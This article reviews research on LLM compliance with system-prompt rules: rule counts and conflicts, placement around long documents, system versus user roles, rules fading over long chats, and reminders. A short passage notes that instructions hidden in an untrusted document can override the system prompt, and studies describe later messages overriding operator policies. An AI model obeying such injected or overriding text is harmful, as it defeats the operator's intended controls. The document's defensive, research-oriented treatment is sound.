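The average conflict score rose from 0.24 with two rules to 2.03 with ten because each rule had more partners, one in a two-rule prompt and nine in a ten-rule prompt. Dividing by the number of partners gives 0.24 and 0.23, so the average pair was no harder to follow in the longer prompts. The paper takes the rise as evidence that conflict accounts for part of the decline in compliance, but the score also counts every failure, including those caused by a rule that is hard to follow by itself.

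A rule is more likely to conflict with another when the prompt contains more rules, so conflict remains a plausible explanation for the fall in compliance. Among prompts with ten rules, those with higher conflict scores tended to have lower compliance, with a correlation of -0.37. This moderate correlation leaves most of the variation in compliance unexplained.

Purpura, Wang and colleagues (2026) report similar evidence for rules in system prompts in *Deconstructing Instruction-Following*. They tested seven models on tasks such as writing marketing emails and product reviews, with up to 20 rules of the sort a business might use. Requiring given keywords made a readability target harder to reach for nearly all the models. Average compliance rose and fell as the number of rules increased from 7 to 15, apparently depending on which rules were present, and dropped for nearly all the models beyond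 15.

Elder and colleagues also tried to recover some of the lost compliance by having the model revise its answer. In their most effective practical method, the model wrote five revisions and a judging model picked the one that seemed to follow the most rules. With ten rules, this raised the share of rules Llama followed from 66% to 70%. Choosing the revision with exact checking programs raised it to 75%, so the judge's mistakes lost about half of the possible gain. Even at 75%, only about 6% of replies would follow all ten rules if failures were independent.

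Vasileva found that asking models to plan before writing didn't help. Giving them five attempts at each task and accepting any that passed raised the share of tasks completed by 22 to 24 percentage points at best. The gain would have been more than 50 points if the attempts had been independent, but the models tended to fail the same tasks each time.

### What to cut from a prompt

Eliav recommends redesigning a prompt once it reaches about 40 simultaneous rules, perhaps by splitting them across several turns or adding a separate check. The study didn't test whether splitting helps. All the rules in these tests applied to every reply, but many rules in a real system prompt apply only in certain situations, such as when a customer asks for a refund. In SysBench, only two or three rules applied to the average user message. If a prompt has 40 rules of that kind, only a few may apply to any one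 reply, so it's worth counting the rules that apply together before cutting any.

Which rules are cut matters more than how many. Suppose a prompt has 20 rules, and a model follows 19 of them 99% of the time each and the other 60% of the time. If failures are independent, about half of its replies follow all 20. Deleting ten of the reliable rules raises that only to 55%, while fixing or removing the weak one raises it to about 83%. In the coding example, asking for a shorter licence notice would probably have helped Claude more than deleting the four rules that weren't causing trouble.

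A developer can most safely delete the rules that the model follows without being told, and can find them by removing a rule and rerunning the same test messages. Rules that software can enforce, such as a maximum length, can move out of the prompt. When two rules clash, the developer can decide which matters more or rewrite them as one.

A rule can also make a model's answers worse even when the model follows it. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) added keyword rules to mathematics problems and tested eight models. The models followed the added rules more than 94% of the time on average, but their score for solving the problems averaged 84%. Making the prompt longer without adding rules had almost no effect. Added rules don't always make answers worse. In Harada and colleagues' test, code passed its functional checks about as often with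 six style rules as with one. Still, a developer who tests only compliance could miss a drop in answer quality.

Deleting a rule can also improve the compliance rate while making the replies worse. Without "don't apologize" in the prompt, the model could no longer break that rule, but it would probably apologize more often.

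## Whether instructions work better before or after long material

Advice about where to put instructions tends to merge three separate choices: whether they go before or after a long document, whether a rule goes early or late in a list of rules, and whether it belongs in the system message or the user message. A rule on the last line of a system prompt is late in its list, but it still comes before a contract the user pastes into the chat. The evidence is different for each choice, and most of it doesn't come from system prompts.

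### What the AI companies recommend

For inputs of 20,000 tokens or more, Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends putting documents near the top of the prompt, above the instructions, examples and question. Anthropic's *Long context prompting tips*, a page from the time of Claude 3, reported that putting the question at the end could improve responses "by up to 30% in tests", especially with several complex documents. The figure dates from August 2024 at the latest, when Willison (2024) quoted it in a post also called *Long context prompting tips*. Anthropic's current guide keeps the advice but omits the figure. "Up to 30%" is the best result, not a typical one, and it refers to response quality, which can improve without the model following more of its rules.

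According to OpenAI's *GPT-4.1 Prompting Guide*, instructions for that 2025 model family worked best when they appeared both before and after the long material. Instructions given only once worked better before the material than after it, which is the reverse of Anthropic's advice. In a help article, OpenAI also tells users to put instructions at the beginning. OpenAI's general guide, *Prompt engineering*, puts background material near the end of the developer message because the material may change from one request to the next. OpenAI's guide to its current models, *Using GPT-6.2*, has no advice on arranging instructions around a long document.

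Google's published advice for Gemini 3, the generation before its current models, is closer to Anthropic's. Tom's Guide's *You're prompting Gemini 3 wrong according to Google's new user guide* reports that Google recommends putting instructions or questions after large amounts of data. Schmid's developer guide, *Gemini 3 Prompting*, gives the same advice for long inputs but recommends putting "behavioral constraints" in the system instruction or at the very top. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* recommends putting prohibitions, format rules and word counts last in complex requests, because the model may drop them if they appear too early.

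"Don't apologize" is both a behavioural constraint and a prohibition, so it would go at the top under Schmid's advice and at the bottom under Google Cloud's. A developer could follow both by writing it in each place, as OpenAI recommended for GPT-4.1.

The companies may disagree partly because their models differ. They may also be advising on different kinds of instructions, such as a request to summarize a contract, which applies to one reply, and a rule about tone, which applies to every reply.

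### Lost in the middle

People often cite *Lost in the Middle*, a 2023 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, to explain advice like this. According to LLM Stats, a website that compares models, the researchers gave models a question and 20 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that passage's position from first to last. Models answered most accurately when it was near either end and least accurately when it was in the middle. With the answer in the middle, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored below the 56.1% it achieved with no passages.

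That model is long obsolete, but newer ones show the same pattern on some tasks. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, tested 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on United Nations reports of 8,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models were best at finding a word or phrase near the beginning or end of a report, and worst when it was in the middle. They showed a similar pattern when writing a missing paragraph.

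When the models had to choose a missing sentence from a list, however, most did best when the sentence came from the middle of the report. Li and colleagues think this happened because sentences in the middle tend to mention specific names and facts that also appear in the sentences around them. The opening and closing sentences of these reports are easier to confuse with one another. The best position for a piece of information therefore depends on what the model has to do with it.

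McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, points out that most research on position tests whether a model can retrieve the answer to a question, whereas a standing rule is always in force. A question such as "When did the bridge open?" shares words and meaning with the passage that answers it, which helps the model find that passage. A user's complaint about a wrong date has no such connection to the rule "don't apologize". The model also needs the opening date only once, but it could break the rule in any sentence it writes.

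Unlike a fact in the tenth of 20 passages, a rule in a system prompt is usually near the start, and models learn in training to give system messages priority. *Lost in the Middle* is therefore only a weak reason to move a system prompt, though it is a good reason to worry about a fact buried in a long document.

### Reading a document with the instruction in view

The order of the instruction and the document affects the model's computation because the model can draw on earlier tokens, but not later ones, as it processes each token. Suppose a user wants a list of the deadlines in a contract. If the request comes first, it can influence how the model represents every clause. If the request comes last, the model has to process the whole contract without it and pick out the deadlines afterwards, although the request is then right next to the reply.

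Each arrangement therefore has an advantage, and putting the instruction at both ends combines them. This is one possible explanation for OpenAI's result with GPT-4.1.

Li and colleagues tested the placement of instructions directly, using a task in which the model chooses the sentence missing from a gap in a report. The instructions normally came after the report, far from any gap near the beginning. The researchers moved them to just after the opening part of the report, or to the middle, without changing the gaps or the candidate sentences. Accuracy rose for gaps near the instructions and fell for those farther away.

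None of these positions was best for the whole document. The test was also quite different from a system prompt, because its instructions described a single task and had to be applied at one point in the text. The task was hard, with average accuracy of only about 21% in the main test. If nearness matters in the same way for standing rules, a rule about the reply should work better at the end of the input, close to the reply. An instruction about one clause of a contract might work better beside that clause. Both are guesses that a developer could test.

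### Early or late in a list of rules

McMillan ran the most careful test of whether a rule's position among other rules matters. The rule told Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". The rule was in CLAUDE.md, a configuration file the agent reads at the start of a session, so this wasn't a test of the system prompt itself. In sessions without the file, the comment appeared in none of 1,669 functions.

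McMillan used a 250-line file and put the rule in five different places, with 50 sessions for each. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Line with the rule | Functions that followed it |
|---|---|
| 2 | 67.7% |
| 63 | 63.2% |
| 128 | 64.0% |
| 187 | 64.0% |
| 250 | 61.8% |

The first position did slightly better than the last, but chance could easily explain the difference. McMillan estimates that the test could rule out effects larger than about six percentage points. A smaller effect is still possible, and a five-point improvement might be worthwhile for an important rule.

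File length made no clear difference either. With the rule near the top, compliance was 60.0% in a 25-line file and 64.0% in a 500-line one. The coding task mattered much more. The agent followed the rule in 71.3% of functions when it built an analytics page, but only 45.1% when it reworked an existing sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall as the agent wrote more functions in a session.

An important limit of the test is that McMillan moved the rule within the file but didn't move the file within the input. A 250-line file is short compared with the code and tool results that can build up in a coding session. By the time the agent was writing its tenth function, line 2 and line 250 were probably both far back in the input, at nearly the same distance.

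Purpura and colleagues found that order mattered in business-writing prompts containing up to 20 rules. *Position, Role or Label?* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) describes the finding as "primacy and recency effects", meaning that rules near the start and end of a list had an advantage over those in the middle.

The two studies may be compatible. The models in Purpura and colleagues' test had to satisfy many rules in one piece of writing, and some of the rules interfered with each other. McMillan tested a single rule that took one short line of code to obey and rarely conflicted with anything else. Position may matter mainly when rules compete, which would also fit Google Cloud's warning about complex requests. Neither study tested this explanation, and they used different models.

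In a list of twenty rules, it's reasonable to put the most important ones first or last. This takes no extra effort, and at worst it will probably make no difference.

### When two instructions can't both be followed

Rules compete most when obeying one means breaking the other. Laddha and colleagues studied this case with 14 open-weight models, twelve from Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Qwen 3.5 families and two gpt-oss models from OpenAI. They ran each Qwen model with its reasoning mode off and on, for 26 configurations in all, and scored nearly 1.9 million replies.

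Each of their 1,080 scenarios had a task and up to five incompatible instructions. In one, the model had to write out account data, and each instruction specified a different style for the field names, such as accountName, account-name or account_name. A program checked which instruction the reply followed. The researchers kept the wording fixed and changed only whether each instruction reached the model through the operator's policy, a configuration file, the user, a tool's output or a saved memory note.

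When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the models followed the first 72% to 95% of the time, depending on the configuration. When the same instructions were in separate messages, the models followed the first only 23% to 63% of the time, and they followed the later one more often in 16 of the 26 configurations. These figures leave out replies that followed neither instruction.

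The families differed most when one of the instructions was an operator's policy at the start of the system message, or of the developer message for gpt-oss, and the other came later in the conversation:

| Model family | First instruction wins, same message | First instruction wins, separate messages | Operator's policy wins against a later instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 72–90% | 25–48% | 6–17% |
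| Qwen 3.5 | 80–95% | 23–63% | 12–42% |
| gpt-oss | 75–76% | 53% | 63–76% |

A model may treat a later message as an update, as a person would if a colleague asked for one thing and then another. Some results on Qwen 3 support this. The model followed the later of two conflicting instructions 17 to 29 percentage points less often when both came before the task than when at least one came after it. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a model may treat an instruction after the task as a correction.

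Putting the policy in the system message did not protect it from later instructions in Qwen 3. Later instructions overrode it even more often than they overrode an early message from the user, a tool or memory. The gpt-oss models usually followed the policy, as OpenAI trained them to do. That training is the obvious explanation for the difference, but the two families also use different chat formats and ran on different software versions, and gpt-oss has only two models.

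The gpt-oss result is also less impressive than it looks in the table, because those models often did nothing when instructions conflicted. If those cases count as failures, the larger gpt-oss model followed the policy 51% of the time and the smaller one 35%. The figure for the Qwen 3.5 model closest in size to the larger gpt-oss was about 30%. Most tests also used one-line policies. When Laddha and colleagues put the instructions for 50 of the tool and file-writing scenarios inside more realistic text, including an operator's prompt of about 200 words, the share of cases in which gpt-oss followed the policy fell by 15 to 30 points.

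When a system message contained two conflicting lines, these models usually followed the first, and followed the second only 11% to 36% of the time. According to OpenAI's guide, however, GPT-4.1 usually follows the one closer to the end. A developer who adds a correction at the end of a long prompt without deleting the old rule may therefore get the new behaviour from one model and the old behaviour from another. Deleting the old rule avoids this with every model. If both rules remain, the replies are unlikely to reveal the problem, since at most 2.9% of those that followed one of two conflicting instructions mentioned a conflict or hedged.

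The results are much weaker evidence about "don't apologize", because no other instruction asks the model to apologize. How well a rule overrides a contrary instruction may not predict how well it overrides a habit such as apologizing.

### System message or user message

Moving a rule from the system message to a user message normally changes both its role and its position. To separate the two, Laddha and colleagues put the operator's policy first both times, once as a real system message and once as a user message with the same text and label. When the task was to call a tool or write a file, the policy did worse as a real system message in all 26 configurations, by 6 to 49 percentage points.

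The crowded system message, rather than the role itself, may have caused the drop, so this result doesn't show that developers should put their policies in user messages. The chat templates for these models write the descriptions of available tools into the system or developer message. The real policy therefore sat beside the tool descriptions, while the labelled copy came after them, closer to the task. In tasks about output format, which offered no tools for the job, the drop didn't appear in any configuration. With gpt-oss, the real role helped in those tasks, by 11 to 14 points.

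Putting the policy last had a large effect on the models that allowed it. The gpt-oss models followed a developer message at the end in about 88% of conflicts, compared with 54% to 63% when the same text was in a user message at the end, so the role itself also had an effect. On Qwen 3, moving the system message from first to last raised the policy's share by 20 to 48 percentage points, but that share was a majority in only three of ten configurations. Qwen 3.5 couldn't be tested this way because its chat template rejects a system message that isn't first.

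There is also no general answer when the rules don't conflict. In Eliav's test with 160 rules, moving them from the system prompt to the user's message helped some models and hurt others.

Shin (2026), in *The Compliance Gap*, tested instructions about how to do a task, such as reading files one at a time instead of in a batch. Shin put the instruction in the system message, the user's message or the tool layer, or repeated it. Across 192 sessions, compliance was 26% for instructions in the tool layer, against a comparison figure of 55%. Tool descriptions explain what a tool does, so a model may have learned to treat them as reference material rather than orders. The lower compliance rate gives developers good reason to move rules out of tool descriptions.

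Placement had a fairly minor influence in Shin's study, accounting for 8.9% of the variation in compliance, compared with 35.8% for the way the request was framed. None of the six models read the files individually when given a plain request to check them. When told "do NOT batch read", Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o mini always read them individually, but GPT-4o never did. The plain request is a questionable test of obedience, since a batch tool is a sensible way to check fifty files. Still, the comparison suggests fixing an unclear instruction before moving it. Removing the tools that allowed the shortcut raised average compliance from 0% to 75%, although Llama reached only 24%.

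### Why the system prompt stays at the front

Even if the end of the input is often a strong position, applications still put their system prompts at the beginning, partly because developers train models on conversations that open with a system message. A model may partly learn to recognize authority by position. Laddha and colleagues cite research by Wang and colleagues, who found that a model's learned separation of roles can depend on how close text is to the start of the input. A system prompt at the end might lose some of its authority, and a model such as Qwen 3.5 doesn't accept one there at all.

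Cost is the other reason. The numbers a model computes for a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two requests begin with exactly the same text, software can store the results for that part and reuse them. This is called prompt caching. Changing a word makes the stored results unusable from that point on. In its general guide, OpenAI therefore recommends starting the prompt with content that an application will reuse.

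Suppose an application has a 3,000-token system prompt, and a user asks ten questions about a 50,000-token contract, each in a separate request. If the question comes after the contract, the software can reuse its processing of all 53,000 tokens from the second question onwards. If the question comes between the system prompt and the contract, the software can reuse its processing of only the first 3,000.

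Caching also helps reconcile some of the companies' conflicting advice. Anthropic puts documents above the question, which is cheap when a user asks many questions about one document. OpenAI's general guide puts documents near the end, which is cheap when the instructions stay the same and each request brings a new document. Both put whatever changes most often last. A developer can use either order to save money without believing that it improves compliance.

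OpenAI recently changed where its main programming interface places instructions that developers supply in a separate field. Starting with GPT-6.2, they go after the rest of the input. OpenAI tells developers to use the field for guidance that applies only to the current request, and to put reusable instructions in a developer message at the start, where the software can cache them. A developer who kept an application's whole system prompt in the field and switched to GPT-6.2 would have moved the prompt from the start of the input to the end, perhaps without noticing. OpenAI bases its advice on caching and doesn't claim that either position produces better compliance.

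### Arranging a long input

For most applications, the sensible starting point is to keep standing rules in the system prompt, followed by the document and then the user's request. If the model breaks an important rule, the developer can repeat it beside the request. This resembles the arrangement that worked best for GPT-4.1 and fits Anthropic's and Google's preference for instructions after long material. It also lets the software cache the system prompt and the document.

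An insurance company's assistant might answer questions about a customer's 40-page policy. Its system prompt has thirty rules, including one that limits answers to 150 words and one that forbids predicting whether the company will pay a claim. The application could repeat those two rules in a single line after each question. Repeating all thirty would use more tokens and surround the question with mostly irrelevant instructions.

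The two copies of the rule have to match. If someone later changes the limit to 120 words in the system prompt but forgets the reminder, the two messages will conflict in the way Laddha and colleagues studied. Storing the rule once and having the software insert it in both places avoids this. Developers also need to choose the reminder's message role. A late developer message did well with gpt-oss, but some models accept only a user message at that point. For Claude Fable 5.1, one of its recent models, Anthropic similarly recommends resending the instruction to call tools in parallel as a system message after each round of tool results in long agent tasks.

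A reminder at the end also helps when the document comes from a stranger. If models tend to follow the later of two conflicting instructions, a command hidden in the document has an advantage over the system prompt. Placing a reminder after the document removes that advantage, though it won't stop every attack.

The evidence isn't strong enough to predict how much any of this will help a particular application, so it's worth testing the rule before the document, after it, and in both places, using real documents and questions. Detecting small differences takes many replies. With 100 replies for each arrangement, a difference between 80% and 90% compliance is only just distinguishable from chance. If the arrangements perform about equally, the developer can keep the single copy in the system prompt, which is the simplest to maintain. If the chat continues after the first answer, the comparison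 should also include later turns, because every new message puts more text between the reminder and the next reply.

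## Why rules fade during a long conversation

Users often complain that models follow their rules less reliably as a chat gets longer. SysBench's five-turn conversations were too short to test this properly, but later studies have tested the same rule over as many as 50 turns.

### Fifty turns under the same rule

In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) simulated 1,400 conversations of 50 turns each. They collected 1,446 rules, such as "All responses must be snarky", from real chat logs and left out those that models tend to follow without being told. Another model wrote the user's side as everyday questions from 200 invented people. The rules were in the user's messages, not in a system prompt. A judging model checked every reply.

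In the simplest version, the user gave one rule in the first message and never changed it. Accuracy fell by an average of 26% across the 11 models between the first turn and the last. The paper's headline figure, a fall of more than 11%, understates the typical decline. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, lost at most 12%. The judge wrongly failed about one in nine replies that followed their rule, but it presumably did so at turn 1 as well as turn 50, so its mistakes are unlikely to explain the decline.

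When a conversation exceeded a model's maximum input, the researchers dropped the oldest text, which could include a rule from the first message. This may explain some of the decline, but it can't explain all of it, because accuracy also fell by 27% on average in a mixed version of the test, where every rule in force had appeared within the previous 15 turns.

Three rules faded faster than one. When the user gave three compatible rules at the start, accuracy fell by 38% on average. When the user gave one rule at the start and added two more at intervals of five or ten turns, it fell by 63%. Part of that larger drop comes from going from one rule to three. But as soon as the user added the third rule, accuracy also fell below that of conversations with all three from the start. This is odd if distance weakens a rule, because the added rules were more recent.

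Each time the user replaced the old rule with a new one, accuracy returned to roughly its first-turn level, then often fell faster than it had the first time.

The simulated user never objected when a model broke a rule, though a real user might. Ten of the 11 models were open-weight, so the averages may understate how reliably the strongest commercial models follow rules.

### When a policy holds

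Rules don't always fade. The system prompts in *PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE* (Varshney, Sreedhar et al., 2025) contained company policies, such as a school's rule that its assistant must not edit students' essays. The 300 policies came from 30 industries and included 1,100 prohibitions that a judge could check from the conversation alone.

In the single-turn setting, the user immediately asked for something the policy prohibited, while in the ordinary multi-turn setting the user first made two to four permitted requests on a related subject. The rate of clear violations differed by at most 0.1 percentage points between the two settings for four of the six models, including GPT-4o, which went from 0.2% to 0.1%. Qwen3-32B's rate fell from 1.0% to 0.3%, and only Llama 3.1 8B got noticeably worse, rising from 3.9% to 7.9%.

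The paper concludes that models are consistently more likely to break rules in multi-turn conversations, but that conclusion rests on a separate adversarial setting, in which another model tried to get the assistant to break its policy. In the ordinary setting, there is almost no sign that rules fade.

These conversations look very different from SEQUOR's, partly because they lasted only three to five turns. The prohibited requests also directly concerned the rules they tested, unlike SEQUOR's everyday questions. The earlier requests were all permitted, so the conversation normally contained no previous reply that broke the policy.

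### Dilution

The most common explanation for fading is that the system prompt gets a smaller share of the model's attention as the conversation grows. Suppose a system prompt has 200 tokens and the model spreads its attention evenly over the whole input. When the conversation has added 200 tokens, the system prompt gets half of the attention. When the conversation has added 19,800 tokens, it gets 1%.

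The idea that rules fade during a long conversation goes back to Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds, each with its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French." To test one copy at a given round, they replaced the other's latest message with a standard question and had a program score the answer. Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 both drifted significantly from their system prompts within eight rounds.

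They then measured what share of its attention a smaller Llama 2 model gave to its system prompt. The share stayed almost level while the model wrote a reply and dropped sharply between turns. If the growing text diluted attention evenly, the share would decline smoothly with every token, regardless of who wrote it, so the arithmetic above is at best part of the explanation. The published measurements come from a single attention head, one of the many units that compute attention weights in parallel. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they had shown only that attention and obedience fell together.

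To test whether attention was the cause, the researchers increased the model's attention to the system prompt. They raised the prompt's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1 and scaled down everything else to compensate. With a power of one half, a share of 4% becomes 20%. The model followed its system prompt better, but stronger adjustments lowered its score on a test of general knowledge.

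*A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (Xiang, 2026) tested dilution more directly in models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Xiang gave a model two different prompts, followed each with the same human-written text, and measured how much the model's internal state still differed. Because the later text was identical, any difference had to come from the prompt.

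The difference shrank roughly in proportion to *t* to the power −α, where *t* is the number of tokens since the prompt. In trained models, α was about 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers, so ten times as much text cut the difference to between a fifth and just over a quarter of its earlier size. It shrank more slowly in untrained models of the same design. Xiang also proves that, under certain conditions, the difference must eventually shrink almost in proportion to 1/*t*, but the proof has no practical use at the lengths measured in trained models.

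Giving the instruction extra attention made these models follow it more often, although they also began to repeat it in their replies. In conversations with several turns, the improvement was only a trend. A boost that grew with the conversation did no better than a constant one of the same average size, so this experiment gives little reason to think that any benefit comes from cancelling a decline over time.

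A model can still recall a rule after the rule's influence has weakened. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs with five to eight firm requirements, such as a budget limit, and had them develop a proposal over six turns. The system prompt told the models to keep track of the requirements. In one version, the user only wrote "Continue." In another, the user pressed for improvements with requests such as "Make it more novel."

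After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model, in a separate copy of the conversation, to restate the requirements. The restatements were 97.3% accurate, and most errors came from answers cut off by a length limit. Yet many final proposals written under pressure departed from at least one requirement. The rate ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama 3.3 70B according to one judging model, and from 42.1% to 98.7% according to a stricter one. The first judge classed most of these departures as stretching a requirement rather than plainly violating it. Human raters found at least one plain violation in 7.7% of the single-reply proposals they checked and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

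Asking a model whether it remembers a rule is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow the rule. Compliance also depends more on what the user says than on the number of turns. On a four-point scale, average compliance was 3.77 for a single reply, 3.66 after a series of "Continue" messages and 3.45 after requests for improvement. The conversations used at most 6.3% of the models' maximum input, so these results don't cover very long chats.

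### Imitation

The other explanation is that a model treats its earlier replies as examples of how to answer. If those replies break a rule, the examples conflict with the rule.

Camassa and Shiller built conversations to measure whether a model follows an instruction or the pattern of earlier replies. The system prompt was only "You are a helpful assistant." The first user message contained an instruction that applied to the whole conversation, such as to answer every question with "USA". They then planted between 1 and 50 question-and-answer pairs in which the assistant did something else, such as answering "EU". Finally, they asked a new question and let the model write its own answer. They tested 13 models, with 35 sets of questions for each combination of instruction and number of planted replies.

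Every model followed the instruction much less often as the planted replies accumulated, in at least some versions of the test. The table gives the number of planted replies at which a model first followed the instruction half the time or less:

| Model | Instruction to repeat a fixed word or phrase | Instruction about full replies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Not reached by 50 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22 |
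| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 16 |
| Kimi K2 | 2 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 without reasoning | 1 or 2 (the paper gives both) | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 | 2 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 1 | 1 |

Most of the 13 models had switched to the pattern's fixed phrase by the third planted reply. Three short questions with one-phrase answers add very little text, so dilution can't plausibly explain the switch. With 50 planted replies, it's harder to separate the effect of the pattern from dilution, because the instruction is also much further back.

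Instructions about full replies, such as translating each question into Russian or writing in a casual style, lasted longer. Averaged over all models and numbers of planted replies, models followed them 43% of the time, against 27% for fixed phrases. Camassa and Shiller tried two more tasks on three of the models to find out why. Sorting each question into "science" or "humanities" requires reading the question but produces one-word answers, and the models did this little more reliably than they gave a fixed phrase. Writing a few sentences about a random animal doesn't require reading the question but produces varied text, and the models did this about as reliably as the full-reply tasks. Varied wording therefore seems to weaken the pattern, perhaps because the model has less to copy exactly.

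Compliance also depended on what the instruction said. Models followed an instruction to say "I love being helpful" 32% of the time and an instruction to say "I hate being helpful" 18% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 followed instructions that fitted its training 87% of the time and those that went against it 6% of the time. Several other models showed almost no difference between the two kinds.

Reasoning before answering greatly helped the two models tested with and without it. GPT-5.2 rose from 57% to 92% on full replies, and Hermes-4 from 4% to 60%. But reasoning could also lead to a wrong answer. In one trace, Hermes wrote that the user had asked for Russian but must have meant French, because the earlier answers were in French. In another, it wrote that "EU" had been a mistake and that it would answer "USA", but then answered "EU".

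The first of those mistakes is somewhat reasonable, since a person who asks for Russian and then accepts 43 French answers without comment may well be happy with French. The test is also artificial because real conversations rarely start with an unbroken run of failures. Its instructions were in a user message, and a system prompt might have held up better or worse.

Other studies find the same tendency with ordinary mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) reports that models make more errors on a long task when earlier turns contain more of their own errors. Larger models did this too, but Qwen3 models didn't when they reasoned before answering. According to *Pigeonholing* (2026), earlier wrong answers can lead a model to make mistakes even on problems it would otherwise answer confidently.

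Imitation could also explain the odd result in SEQUOR. When a user adds a rule at turn 11, the conversation already contains ten replies written without it. Canaverde and colleagues suggest instead that models have trouble retaining earlier rules or combining them with new ones. Their test doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Models may even imitate the other speaker. In Li and colleagues' experiment, each chatbot gradually began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it had never seen.

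### After one apology

Suppose a system prompt contains "Don't apologize", and a user tells the model that it gave the wrong opening date for the Forth Bridge. The model breaks the rule and replies, "I'm sorry for the confusion. It opened in 1890." That reply stays in the conversation the model receives with every later message.

When the user complains about another date, the input contains one rule against apologizing and one example of the assistant answering a complaint with an apology. The example is closer to the new reply than the rule is and looks much more like the current situation. It also begins with a stock phrase, which is probably easier to copy than a whole varied reply.

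Following a rule early in a conversation helps a model follow it later less than one might expect. If the rule is not to apologize, twenty ordinary answers without an apology give the model little evidence of how to respond to a complaint, because few people would apologize in them anyway. An earlier exchange is a useful example only if it shows a complaint followed by a plain correction.

Suppose a model told not to apologize does so after 10% of complaints until its first apology, and after 30% from then on. Over ten complaints, the chance of no apology is about 35%, the same as if the rate had stayed at 10%, because until the first apology the model has no earlier one to imitate. But the average number of apologies is 1.7 instead of 1.0, and in conversations with at least one apology it is about 2.6 instead of 1.5. Some users would then see the model follow the rule every time, while for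 others the rule would seem to have stopped working, even though the model and prompt were the same.

### Reminders

Repeating a rule counters dilution by putting the rule close to the next reply again. Li and colleagues inserted the whole system prompt before the user's messages, hidden from the user, which worked especially well in later rounds. *Drift No More?* (2025) also found that reminders of the goal reduced drift, and that drift levelled off instead of growing without limit. The recovery in SEQUOR when a new rule arrived is also encouraging, although that test replaced rules instead of repeating them.

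Kruthof had models review the brief after the second and fourth turns, with more mixed results. The share of proposals that departed from a requirement fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama 3.3 70B. This is consistent with some models breaking rules for reasons other than losing track of them.

A specific reminder is probably better than a general one. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) compared telling a model to reflect on its assigned character with repeating the full character description. Repeating the description did modestly better overall. It worked for both subtle and vivid characters, while the general reminder worked only for vivid ones. The paper describes the advantage as tentative.

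Inserting a 3,000-token system prompt before each of 50 messages adds 150,000 tokens, while a 20-token reminder of the one rule that keeps failing adds 1,000. It makes sense to start the reminders early, since an automated auditor flagged the first problem by the second turn in 72% of the conversations under pressure that it classed as drifting.

But a reminder leaves the bad replies in place, so one option is to tell the model to disregard them. Camassa and Shiller warned six models in advance that some replies would be planted and that they should return to the instruction afterwards. Five improved, with Gemma 3 12B rising from 14% to 54%, but Llama 3.3 70B fell from 100% to 52%. With only 15 trials in each setting, the average gain could easily be due to chance. If the rule is against apologizing, pointing out the mistake may also prompt another apology, because "You apologized again"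 is another complaint.

### Restarting and editing

Starting a new conversation removes the accumulated text and the bad examples. At best, this restores compliance to its first-turn rate, so it won't help with a rule that the model often breaks immediately. It also discards everything else the user and the model have established.

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) measured how much of that material matters by having four models answer the later messages in real conversations with different amounts of history. Deleting all the history made the answers substantially worse, even though 36.4% of the later messages made sense on their own. Keeping the user's messages but replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary often gave better answers than the full history.

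One of their examples shows how old replies can cause errors in new ones. A user asked for code using one method of analysing data and later asked for a different method. The model carried over a setting from its earlier code that didn't belong in the new version, but it wrote the new code correctly when it couldn't see the earlier code.

Huang and colleagues measured answer quality, not compliance with rules, but their result suggests that users could sensibly restart by opening a new chat with a short summary of the facts and decisions so far. A summary of "I'm sorry for the confusion. It opened in 1890" would normally keep the date and omit the apology.

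Editing the conversation history is more precise. A developer's software can delete "I'm sorry for the confusion" from the saved reply before the next request. In apps that allow it, a user can get a similar effect by regenerating the reply or rewording the message before it. In the hypothetical case above, removing each apology as it occurred would keep the rate at 10%.

None of these studies tested that exact repair. The best evidence for it is indirect. Models followed instructions more often when Camassa and Shiller planted fewer bad replies. Editing also limits prompt caching, and if the user still sees the apology and writes "Stop saying sorry", the model's copy of the conversation will contain no apology to explain the remark. Deleting only the apology and keeping the correction at least ensures that the model still has the right date.

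## Whether negative rules fail more often than positive ones

A long chat can weaken any rule, but "don't apologize" may have an additional weakness, because it names a behaviour without saying what to do instead. *Compact Constraint Encoding for LLM Code Generation* (2026) states the common view that "use X" appears easier to follow than "do not use Y", presumably because the prohibition requires the model to suppress something it was about to do. Testing this directly is difficult, and the paper instead infers it from a different finding, that models tend to break rules that go against their coding habits.

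### What a fair comparison requires

*Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 60 coding tasks, with rules in system prompts, project files, tool descriptions and user messages, among other places. Models broke rules that forbade something or set a maximum 20.8% of the time, and rules that required something or set a minimum 23.8% of the time. The scoring was rough, since a judging model decided most cases and a similar judge had agreed with people only 69% of the time. Comparing failure rates in ordinary prompts also doesn't settle whether negative rules fail more often because of their wording, since the rules differ in other ways too.

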